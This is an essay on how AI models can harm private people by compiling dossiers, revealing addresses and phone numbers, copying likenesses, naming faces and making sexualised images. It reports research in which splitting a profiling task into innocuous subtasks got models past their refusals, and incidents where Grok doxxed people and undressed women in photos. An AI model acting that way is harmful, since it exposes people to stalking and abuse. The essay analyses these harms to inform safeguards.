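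The model should say which of its statements it is unsure about. A general warning that AI makes mistakes helped OpenAI in court, but this user can't tell from it which sentence to doubt. The model could say that it is confident about the verdict, less sure of the year, and unable to confirm from memory whether she also testified. It should not directly quote anything she said outside the court, because it would probably be reconstructing her words. It should suggest checking court reports from the time.

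If the model is unsure what part a murdered man's sister played in the case, it should say so and stop there. A guess might make her look like a suspect, and the user can find the missing detail in a newspaper archive in a few minutes.

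## Searching the web and compiling dossiers

A model that can search the web is less likely to make up facts about the engineer, because it can read what he and other people have written about him. It can also read and organize almost all of that material in a few minutes. Even if every fact in the result is true, public and trivial, the engineer could have good reason to object to having them collected in one place.

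### Why harmless facts can add up to harm

The law professor Daniel Solove calls this problem *aggregation*. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005) sorts privacy problems by the activity that causes them, and places aggregation among those that arise when someone processes information they already have. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes his central idea that one piece of data tells you little, but combined pieces "begin to form a portrait of a person".

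A dossier can include facts that appear in none of its sources. In their study of AI profiling, Chen and colleagues describe a volunteer with a public account about hobbies. No single post was sensitive, but the researchers' system combined the posts to work out the volunteer's weekly routine, the location of the family home and roughly how much money they had to spend. The volunteer confirmed that this was right and was deeply shocked.

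Solove also argues that aggregation upsets people's expectations about how much others will find out. The engineer mentioned his house move in passing to a few programmers and could not have considered how it would look beside a race result from six years later. A profile can also mislead because it removes the circumstances of each remark. Listed together, a bad knee, a house move and a parent's illness might suggest a man in crisis, when he mentioned them over a period of fifteen years.

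Chen and colleagues asked 60 people how invasive they found different ways a stranger might learn about someone. They rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than conclusions drawn from one, and both as more invasive than facts anyone could find with a simple search. But they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all. People seem to object more consistently to a compiled profile than to the search itself, which gives developers a reason to restrict what a model compiles as well as which facts it may read.

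Solove (2026) defends the taxonomy against María Angel and Ryan Calo, who doubt that a list of loosely related problems can define privacy. A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a profile that helps someone wait outside the engineer's house is dangerous whether or not the danger counts as a privacy problem.

### Practical obscurity

*Practical obscurity* is the protection people get because scattered records take effort to find and connect. The idea entered American law in United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government files but exempts some personal information. The FBI keeps such records, known as rap sheets, on millions of people. FIRE's *United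 States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee* explains that the bureau compiles their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms from local, state and federal agencies.

The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but refused to release the surviving brother's. The correspondent could have found information about the surviving brother's arrests at local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the FBI (U.S. Department of Justice, *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly*, 1989). The justices saw a great difference between records that someone might find after a diligent search around the country and a summary held in one place. According to the Society of American Archivists' summary of the holding, the privacy interest is at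 its strongest and the public interest at its weakest when the file is a compilation about a private citizen and not a record of what the government is doing.

The ruling covers only what the government must hand over. Newspapers may still gather the same facts from courthouses and publish them. But a developer's position is in some ways closer to the FBI's than to a newspaper's, because the developer controls a tool that can compile the record and must decide whether to give the result to anyone who asks.

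A developer shouldn't copy everything in the decision, though. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, points out how narrowly the Court defined the public interest, which covers only information about the government's own conduct. Practical obscurity also benefits a landlord who has lost deposit disputes in three counties, and a prospective tenant has good reason to want someone to connect those records.

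Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman extended the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They argue that online information is obscure to the extent that it lacks any of four things: visibility in search engines, open access, a link to an identifiable person, and enough clarity for an outsider to understand it. Anyone can open the engineer's old posts, which carry his name, but his personal remarks sit in long threads about software faults that few outsiders would read or follow. The potter's videos are easy to find and understand but don't give his full name. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search) can read through the engineer's long threads and so remove most of his obscurity, even if nothing on the forum changes.

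### From a name to a profile

In outline, an agent that compiles a profile does four things. It *searches* for pages that might concern the person, then *matches* them, deciding which are about that person and which are about a namesake. It *infers* things the pages don't state. Finally, it *synthesises* the results into one account, deals with contradictions and decides what to look for next. It may repeat the cycle many times.

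A mistake in matching can attach another person's criminal record to the engineer. An agent may also infer an address that nobody published, so a rule against repeating published addresses isn't enough. Synthesis then puts all this into a form that a hostile reader can use immediately.

Agents can also profile people who don't use their names. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four cooperating agents that profiled pseudonymous Reddit users from their posts. The system inferred an average of 86 attributes per user, including health conditions and relationships, and the researchers estimate that it was over 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found nearly all of the inferences reasonable, but they couldn't confirm them because they didn't know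 who the users were. The researchers deliberately left out the step of attaching names to the profiles, but such detailed profiles make that step easier, and people like the potter rely on it being difficult.

### Dossiers on volunteers

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that writes dossiers using only sources anyone can query online (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026). They tested it on people who had agreed to take part. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, the agent matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

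*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, describes a test in which three investigators and an AI agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators could use AI as well as their usual tools. After about four hours, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

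Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators had to work entirely online. They might have done better if they could have phoned a neighbour or visited an address. These limits matter less for the engineer than for the detective trade, because someone who has lost an argument on a forum was never likely to spend $284 on a detective but might well spend $16.

In the other part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, of whom 89 read theirs in full and rated it. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100 each. The volunteers rated their accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate of how long a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. They may have misjudged how fast a professional works, but even 10 hours would deter most people from trying.

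Some volunteers found that they had kept their secrets less well than they thought. For one, the agent put together timelines showing that two relationships overlapped, which the volunteer said "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent also deduced the home address of a volunteer who was sure it wasn't recorded anywhere online. A third volunteer's dossier included a father's disappearance years ago, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know about.

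Almost every volunteer (97%) also found at least one mistake. SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that in a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. At that rate, a dossier with several hundred statements would contain ten or more false ones among accurate details. In one minor mistake, the agent attributed a family cat's Facebook page to the volunteer's sister. In a more serious one, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could destroy someone's career.

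It is hard for people to protect themselves from agents that compile dossiers. The researchers planted false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend, but the agent noted in its dossier that the person appeared to be deliberately obscuring the record. Checking the claim about the girlfriend added only 5% to the agent's costs.

Among participants, 42% said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14% said they should usually help, and the rest presumably thought it depends. People who volunteer to have an AI investigate them are probably less worried about privacy than most, so support for refusal may be higher among the general public. Paleka and colleagues want companies to test models for this kind of misuse before releasing them, as they already do for hacking.

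### Which models refused

Chen and colleagues' main experiment also used volunteers, 30 first authors from a computer science conference. The researchers entered each volunteer's name and affiliation into each product and counted how often it declined to build a profile.

| Setting | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Model without web search | 0% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Model with web search | 0% for every model |
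| "Deep research" mode, which searches in many steps | 0% for four products, 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| The researchers' own agent | 3% to 30%, depending on the model inside it |

Several models often refused without a search tool but stopped refusing once they had one. Their refusals probably reflected a lack of information more than a concern for privacy, which should have made them more careful once they could search. These models are old, so their refusal rates don't describe current products, but developers can still make the mistake of testing refusals with search turned off.

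A product that never refused did not necessarily produce a useful profile. With plain search, GPT-4o's claims were 71% accurate, while DeepSeek V3's were 3% accurate. Meta AI's deep research mode listed about 18 claims per person, and fewer than 1% of them were correct. In many of these cases, the harm to a real person would have come from false claims.

The researchers' own agent did much better. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them accurate, while human experts found 15 and made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but the version they priced at under $3 took about 21 minutes. A version using GPT-4o was nearly as accurate and took about five minutes. Academics leave unusually tidy records, so the researchers repeated the test on 30 volunteers from mixed backgrounds, who checked the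 results themselves. The agent was still 92% accurate and took about six minutes per person.

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its own deep research mode but only 3% when it worked inside the researchers' agent. The agent gave it tasks that each look like ordinary office work, which were to score a search result, extract details from a page or update a list, and never explicitly told it to investigate anyone.

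For the same reason, the defences that Chen and colleagues tried hardly worked. They instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, but the models almost always carried on. GPT-4o did best, declining 7% of the requests at one stage. They also tested text that people could put on their own web pages to confuse an agent, but it worked at most 0.23% of the time.

Lin, Pi and colleagues state in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that mainstream assistants often refuse requests that resemble doxxing, which means exposing someone's private details to strangers. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because a request for a profile of a named researcher may not look like doxxing. If so, the models were reacting to a hostile tone and would have helped a stalker who asked politely.

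### Home addresses and phone numbers

*Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré, December 2025) describes a simpler test by reporters at the technology site Futurism. They gave the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. The site reported that Grok gave correct, current home addresses for ten of them, old addresses for seven and work addresses for four. In a dozen other cases it gave details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names, and it refused outright once.

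The reporters had asked only for addresses, but Grok frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. Volunteering these details is a separate fault from answering the question, and it is easier to fix because nobody had claimed to need information about the relatives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. Its terms of service forbid using Grok to violate a person's privacy.

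The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classes the episode as an incident that caused harm, rather than a hazard. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, noted that some of the addresses in Futurism's screenshots were credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. A determined person could therefore have found those addresses without Grok. But such databases are crowded and confusing, as Dupré points out, and Grok sorted the information for free.

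In May 2026 MIT Technology Review published an article by Eileen Guo about chatbots giving out real phone numbers. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian version, describes how Gemini gave an Israeli software engineer's private number as the customer service number for a payment app. A stranger messaged him for help with an account. The app's support staff confirmed that he didn't work there and that they offered no help by WhatsApp. He found that someone had posted his number on a local website in 2015, which may be where Gemini got it. In another case, a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab, says that she is continuing her research on the subject.

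These are individual cases, so they can't show how often chatbots do this. Guo also quotes DeleteMe, a company that removes people's details from the internet, as saying customer queries about generative AI rose 400% in seven months, to several thousand. DeleteMe profits from such worries, and some of the increase must come from the growing use of chatbots.

In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a real one that he no longer used, along with a former address, apparently from an old records request. It also gave the number of a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give his number. Gemini suggested two email addresses that he publishes himself. This was the best of the five responses because it lets readers contact him in a way he chose. Grok's refusal may mean that xAI has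 tightened its rules since Futurism's test, but one request about one journalist isn't enough evidence to tell.

Novak also recalls that American cities once delivered a book of names, addresses and phone numbers to every home, and people considered that normal. This is a fair reminder that phone numbers aren't inherently secret. But a phone book covered one area, households could pay to stay out of it, and people couldn't use it to look up the names of a household's children.

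### Reasons to look someone up

Most people who look up a stranger have decent reasons. If a model refused all of them, some tenants would lose deposits and some people would go on dates with someone who had lied to them. But these users usually need much less than a profile, because they want to know about one role the person has or check one claim.

A tenant needs to know whether a landlord owns the flat, whether courts or officials have ruled against them, and whether former tenants got their deposits back. Letting homes is a public role, so a model should help with all of this, even if it means connecting records from several counties. The answer could be long, but it should stick to the landlord's role and leave out their divorce and children.

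Someone meeting a date for the first time usually has details to check, such as a name, a job and a photograph the date sent. The model can say whether public information is consistent with the name and job the date gave, and it can mention a conviction for violence if it is confident that it has the right person. It doesn't need to list former partners or say where the date lives. A violent former partner could pretend to be a nervous date, and an answer limited to details the user already has reveals less to that person. The model shouldn't confirm even a guess about where someone lives, because a persistent user could try one address after another.

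Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who buys a background report from a screening company needs the candidate's written permission, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. A recruiter who runs a private search with a chatbot may avoid both safeguards. If the model confuses the candidate with someone who has the same name, the candidate may never find out. A model can check the degree, jobs and code that a candidate has listed without investigating them further.

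Journalists sometimes need a broad search, but often about a subject rather than a person. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how reporters used AI agents, under human supervision, to sift ten thousand Russian social media posts for an investigation into a nationalist vigilante movement. An investigation of a minister may require something close to a full profile, including relatives' companies. A model can't verify that a user is a journalist, but it doesn't need to in this case, because the minister's public role makes those companies relevant whoever asks. The main drawback of limiting searches on private people is that a reporter who rightly suspects one of fraud would get only narrow answers from the model and would have to do the rest of the research by hand.

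A full profile is most clearly justified when someone asks for their own. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers use their results to ask websites to remove material, and some sites did so. Volunteers need the full results for this, because a partial answer could leave out the most harmful material. But a stalker could make the same request by posing as the person they are targeting. In Novak's test, only Grok's reply mentioned that the number he asked for was his own. A developer that wants to offer full profiles should therefore do so through a separate service and verify the user's identity first, as it would before giving someone access to an account.

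### The engineer, one question at a time

Suppose the man who lost an argument with the engineer gives no reason for his interest and asks a model these questions in order:

1. What software does he maintain?
2. What did he say about security in his last talk?
3. Who employs him?
4. At what time of day does he usually answer questions?
5. How did he do in his charity race?
6. Has he moved house recently?

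The engineer's talks and conference biography answer the first three. Someone in another time zone who wants help with a bug could sensibly ask the fourth. A model could answer the fifth for a stranger who asked how the race went. He mentioned the house move himself. A model that considered each question separately might answer all six, and the man would then know roughly where the engineer lives and when he is at home.

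The series becomes a dossier at the fifth answer. An interest in the software explains the man's first four questions, but only the engineer himself connects them to the fifth, about the race. The fourth and fifth answers also reveal more together, because the engineer's posting hours suggest a routine and a local race suggests a town. The model should decline the fifth and sixth questions and say that it will gladly keep discussing the engineer's work but won't assemble details of his private life.

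A model that counted facts would draw the line in the wrong place. The conference organiser's introduction might contain twenty, but all of them concern his talks and code. Looking for the most sensitive item wouldn't help either, since a finishing time is less revealing than an employer's name.

People routinely tell one stranger something they would withhold from another, so refusing this man the race result need not be inconsistent. A neighbour might tell a visitor what time you usually get home, but would think again if the visitor had just asked whether you live alone. If the man is innocent, he loses very little and can look up the result on the organiser's website.

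He could also ask the fifth question in a new conversation, where the model would have no record of the first four. The model can't fix this weakness by itself, but he would then have to know what to ask for and put the answers together himself, which restores some of the effort that used to protect the engineer. The developer could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but it would then be building profiles of its own users. The case for such checks is stronger for accounts that send thousands of automated requests to extract details about named people, because a model working inside an agent like Chen and colleagues' may receive only one page at a time.

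If the man simply asks for everything about the engineer, the model should give him what it would give the organiser and let him ask for anything else he needs. It should also limit its searching. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents and found that all of them took in data outside the scope of their tasks, at rates from about 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. More capable agents tended to take in more. When asked follow-up questions after the task, agents also disclosed information they should have withheld. An agent that has read the thread about the parent's illness might mention it later, so it shouldn't open that thread if it only needs to know what software the engineer maintains.

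## Images, voices and characters of real people

An AI-generated picture of the engineer can show something that never happened, and viewers tend to believe it before they think to check. A dossier on him may also be unwelcome, but it consists mostly of real events.

A user can get someone's likeness by typing a name and letting the model rely on its training data, or by uploading a photograph or recording for it to copy. A user can also show the model a face and ask whose it is. Developers designed their early defences for famous people, so those defences often do little to protect a private person like the shopper.

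### Drawing a person from a name

An image model learns from pictures paired with captions. Once enough captions pair a name with the same face, a user can type the name and get the face. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted how often celebrities, politicians and painters appeared in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and found that its imitations suddenly became recognisable after a few hundred images.

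Someone who has been in the news can easily reach a few hundred pictures. News and gossip sites ran stills from the shopper's clip with her name underneath, so a model trained since then may be able to draw her. The potter's face appears in far more pictures, but only with his first name, and typing that name would probably produce a different man. Nobody seems to have measured how many pictures a model needs for semi-public people, and newer models may need fewer.

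OpenAI's early rules covered only public figures. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several safeguards for an image model that users reached through ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others, for example changing "Lebron James as a jockey" to describe a professional basketball player as a jockey. OpenAI also kept a blocklist of names and used a classifier to check finished images for public figures. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduced ChatGPT's instructions, which prohibited creating images of "politicians or other public figures".

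OpenAI tested these measures with 500 machine-written prompts that asked for public figures. An early version of the system depicted a public figure in 2.5% of its images, and the finished version depicted none. The finished version refused about 63% of 500 harder prompts from a user trial, but 0.7% still led to a picture of a public figure.

OpenAI tried to identify the people in the pictures by using a classifier to find faces, asking GPT-4 to name them and having people review the labels. A result of zero therefore means that neither GPT-4 nor a reviewer recognised anyone. If the system had drawn a perfect likeness of the shopper, the test would probably have counted it as showing no real person. Testers also found that they could get a picture of a famous person by hinting at who it was instead of giving the name. "The woman from the queue video" is a hint of that kind, and a list of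 names would not catch it.

A developer could add semi-public people to the list, but most of them share their names with other people. Blocking a name in text answers has the same drawback. The developer would also have to hear about each new viral clip and decide whether to add its subject.

When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it stopped blocking images of adult public figures and applied the rules it used for uploaded photographs of anyone (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). Those rules forbid erotic and hateful images, among others. Public figures could opt out. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called this much more permissive than the DALL-E policy. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company didn't want to be the arbiter of who was "important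 enough" to protect, so it offered an opt-out to anyone its models could depict. In a comment, a reader asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

The two descriptions of the opt-out differ on whether it covers private people who are widely visible online. The addendum offered it to public figures, while Jang offered it to anyone the model could draw. Even under Jang's version, the shopper would have to suspect that a model could draw her and then find out how to object.

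### Copying a photograph or a recording

Being unknown protects people only when the model has to rely on its training data. A user who uploads a still from the clip supplies the shopper's face, so it no longer matters whether the shopper appeared in that data. In 2022, Google researchers used a method called DreamBooth to teach an image model a new subject from three to five pictures and some extra training. Current products need only one picture, and they keep improving. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) advertises better preservation of the subjects in reference photos.

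A rule about names can fail to block images of even the most famous people. Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo* reports that in a 2025 test, Gemini refused a reviewer's written request for a picture of Donald Trump on the grounds that it could not create images of recognisable people. It made one as soon as the reviewer uploaded Trump's official portrait.

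Google has since made it easy to depict private people on purpose. With the user's permission, Gemini can use their Google Photos library to make pictures of people close to them (heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*). Android Authority explains that Gemini is guided by the labels users have given to people in their albums. This is charming for a birthday card, but it also means that a user who has labelled photographs of an ex-partner can make pictures of that person with just a first name, which would be useless to the model on its own.

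A model that could look up a stranger's picture online and copy it could also remove the protection of being unknown. Google has blocked this in one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, says the model can use pictures from Google Image Search as references, but not real-world images of people. The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* confirms that the search doesn't work for people. Other developers should adopt this restriction, because users lose little (they can still upload a picture they have) and it becomes harder to produce someone's likeness from their name.

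In March 2024 OpenAI described a system that could imitate a speaker's voice from a 15-second recording, and held back a wide release. It proposed that anyone who released such a tool should verify that the speaker had agreed, and should keep a "no-go" list of voices too similar to those of prominent figures. A potter who has published hundreds of hours of himself talking would not be on that list, so only the consent check would help him. When Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, four required little more than ticking a box to claim the right to clone the voice. OpenAI was stricter with GPT-4o, which may speak only in preset voices. It added a classifier to block any others, partly because the model had on rare occasions in testing begun to imitate the user's voice.

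An upload can show anyone, so a developer has to judge what the user wants to do with the face. Most written policies address intended use, though often in general terms. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out harassment and sexually explicit material but contain no separate rule on real people's likenesses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policies, quotes Google's terms for users as forbidding deceptive content that "misrepresents real events or people". That would cover fake footage of the shopper hitting someone, but not an openly fictional cartoon of her.

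Enforcement is imperfect. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 warns that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. On prompts written to break its rules, OpenAI's filters caught 96% of the violating images in the standard mode and 87.5% in a mode that reasons and searches the web first, although the second mode produced far fewer violations to begin with. OpenAI gave no separate figure for real people's likenesses, and its filters may do worse on them, since whether a picture is harmful can depend on who is in it. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, so even one failure per million images would mean 4,000 failures a week.

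### Consent in advance or objection afterwards

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a video generator that blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. A person recorded their own face and voice, chose who could use them and could withdraw permission later. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. An optional setting restricted videos that would put them in embarrassing situations.

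For the shopper this is far better than an opt-out, because she is safe without having to do anything or even know that Sora exists. OpenAI uses other checks as well as consent. In its tests with hostile prompts, the filters stopped 98.4% of sexual videos that used someone's likeness and 96% of those that didn't.

OpenAI later loosened the rule. By March 2026 users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that everyone in them had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). The company applied stricter limits to these videos than to cameos. This was sensible because an uploader's promise is much weaker than the subject's own consent, and people are most likely to lie about consent when the subject would refuse it.

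OpenAI then ended the experiment for other reasons. It closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, the version for software developers (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). Civil society groups complained that the company had left people without redress for "reverberating" harms (Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). They had a point, because closing the app removed the control that let people find and delete videos of themselves, but not the copies kept elsewhere.

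Google relies more on complaints. According to a Google help page, people can report that someone else used Gemini to generate or alter their likeness. The complainant must be an adult with a personal account, pass a selfie check and upload the offending image or video. Google may then restrict the account of whoever made it. Getting the content removed requires a separate request. Google gives no updates on its investigation.

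The selfie check makes sense, since otherwise anyone could pose as the victim. But the procedure depends on the victim finding the file. The potter would probably hear about a fake advertisement from his followers, while the shopper might never see a video that circulates among her new colleagues. Even if she did, few people in her position would like sending a selfie to another technology company.

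Realistic video or speech of a private person should therefore require that person's consent in advance. Drawings and written fiction shouldn't, because nobody mistakes them for recordings and a consent rule would prevent much harmless work. For a realistic still image, a developer could reasonably accept the user's word that the person consents when the scene is ordinary, such as a grandmother at a birthday party she missed, and require stronger evidence when the image would harm the person if people believed it.

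Dead people can neither consent nor object. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a legal critique, points out that Sora still allowed videos of dead celebrities after OpenAI had tightened its rules for living ones. OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions" (CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). The sister's brother has no estate with lawyers, so a developer should let close relatives object on behalf of someone like him. It should also refuse to make a realistic video of his murder even if nobody has objected.

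### Putting a name to a face

Face identification would harm the shopper most, because on the first day viewers had her face and lacked only her name. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for this before letting the public show it pictures. The GPT-4V system card (2023) reports tests on celebrities, politicians, "semi-private" people and private people. The testers used standard collections of celebrity photographs and pictures of members of Congress for the public figures, and photographs of employees for the other two groups. OpenAI reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people and to name them correctly 0% of the time.

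Employees are an odd substitute for people like the shopper. If few captioned pictures of the employees existed online, the model might never have been able to name them, so a score of zero would prove little. The refusal rate is more informative, because a model that refuses to name anyone doesn't need to distinguish private people from public ones.

Anthropic has taken the same approach. In instructions published in 2024, it told Claude to respond as if it were completely face-blind. Claude could describe a person in a photograph and use a name the user supplied, but could not confirm that the name was right. This last restriction stops users from identifying someone by testing one name after another.

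The rule also blocks some harmless requests. Blind people who tested GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes wanted to know about the faces around them, as sighted people do, and a historian with an unlabelled photograph of a 1950s cabinet meeting has an innocent reason to ask who is in it. Letting a model name only very famous people would still be risky, because the model would have to recognise a face before judging how public the person is, and it may mistake a private person for a celebrity they resemble. The Chinese woman whom a commenter wrongly named as the person in a restaurant video suffered from this kind of error. It is safer for the model to use what is written in the picture, such as a caption or the name on a football shirt, and otherwise to describe people without naming them. Even then, it should leave out stray clues such as an address label on the potter's parcels.

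A chatbot's refusal to identify strangers does little to protect them if other tools will identify them. In 2024 two Harvard students showed that they could learn strangers' names within moments of looking at them by connecting Meta's camera glasses to existing search tools. They didn't release the software, and said they wanted to warn people. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning face recognition for its glasses. The options it was considering included recognising the wearer's own connections and recognising strangers with public accounts on Meta's platforms.

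The choice between these options would greatly affect semi-public people. Help with remembering an acquaintance's name is useful, and the acquaintance has usually already given it to the wearer. A public account is much weaker permission. The potter opened his so that people could watch him make bowls, and he would be surprised to learn that it let a stranger on a train identify him. Glasses also remove the pause in which someone has to take a picture, upload it and think about what they are doing. Makers of these glasses should require people to opt in before strangers can identify them.

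### Sexualised images

Sexualised images are the clearest case, because no public role, however prominent, gives anyone a legitimate interest in a fabricated nude. Even so, developers don't always enforce the rule against making such images.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or see-through clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly under the original pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so its estimate doesn't show how many of the sexualised images depicted real people who hadn't agreed.

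xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the failure was not for want of a written rule. X first limited image requests to paying users, which put a price on the abuse. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other, telling it that the subjects had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a later round. Rival chatbots declined the same requests.

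The United States had passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal provisions apply to publication, so they do not cover someone who makes a forgery and keeps it. They also apply only to images that show nudity or sexual conduct, and most of the bikini pictures showed neither.

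The European Union has instead targeted the tools. An amendment to its AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless they have given explicit consent, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). It affects general-purpose developers as well as the makers of specialist "nudify" apps. General-purpose developers need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they can offer a system in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

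On that description, the EU ban may not cover a picture of someone in a bikini either. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)), so the boundary may become clearer. Developers needn't wait for the guidelines to have their models refuse to undress a real person by any amount, since the insult lies in doing it to someone who didn't ask. Enforcement has started slowly, with nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible in the EU after the ban began (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026)).

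### Characters, satire and fiction

A text model can depict people too. In October 2024 Drew Crecente, whose daughter Jennifer was murdered in 2006, discovered that someone had used her name and yearbook photograph to make a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters for others to talk to. The bot's profile described her as an expert on video games. Character.AI removed it after he complained. It is easy to see why a father would find the bot unbearable, even though nothing about it was sexual or threatening and its maker may not have known who Jennifer was.

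Unlike a novelist, who chooses every line a real person speaks and can take responsibility for it, the maker of a chatbot character writes only a description, and the model then makes up the person's opinions, memories and confessions in conversations with users. A character based on the sister might tell a stranger that she had always suspected her brother's friend. A site that hosts characters should therefore require consent from any living private person whose name, face or recognisable life story a character uses, and should remove a character based on a dead person if close family ask.

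The objection to all such rules is that people have always depicted each other without asking. Memoirs are full of mothers, former husbands and bad bosses who never agreed to appear. Satirists mock the powerful, but also local landlords and headmasters, who have power over their tenants and pupils. There would be very little satire if its subjects could veto it. Image models also let people who can't draw make the kind of pictures cartoonists have always made, so refusing these requests restricts them but not trained artists.

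American courts have given this argument a lot of weight. In Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a vicious parody of a famous preacher, partly because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. Fiction about much less well-known people is also protected. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, sued over The Hurt Locker, claiming that its hero was based on him. He had no public career, although a journalist had written a magazine article about his work in Iraq. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the First Amendment protected the film, because storytellers may use the lives of real people, whether or not those people are ordinary.

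The free-expression objection applies to AI companies even though they are not governments, because a handful of developers make the tools that billions of people use to write and draw, and nobody can appeal to a judge when a model refuses. A model that declined every depiction of a private person would be useless for memoir, and most of what it refused would never have hurt the people depicted. Models should therefore help whenever the audience can see that a depiction is invented or a matter of opinion, largely regardless of whether the subject would like the result. For example, a model should help a writer with a scene about a cruel stepfather.

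But the argument depends on people being able to see that the material is invented. A cartoon persuades people, if at all, by exaggerating something they can judge for themselves, while a realistic video of an event that never happened persuades them because they mistake it for evidence. Falwell's parody carried a disclaimer in small print on the same page, but a video can lose its caption when someone reposts it. The right to mock the shopper for shouting in a queue therefore doesn't include a right to make a realistic video of her hitting someone when she didn't.

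### Five requests about the potter and the shopper

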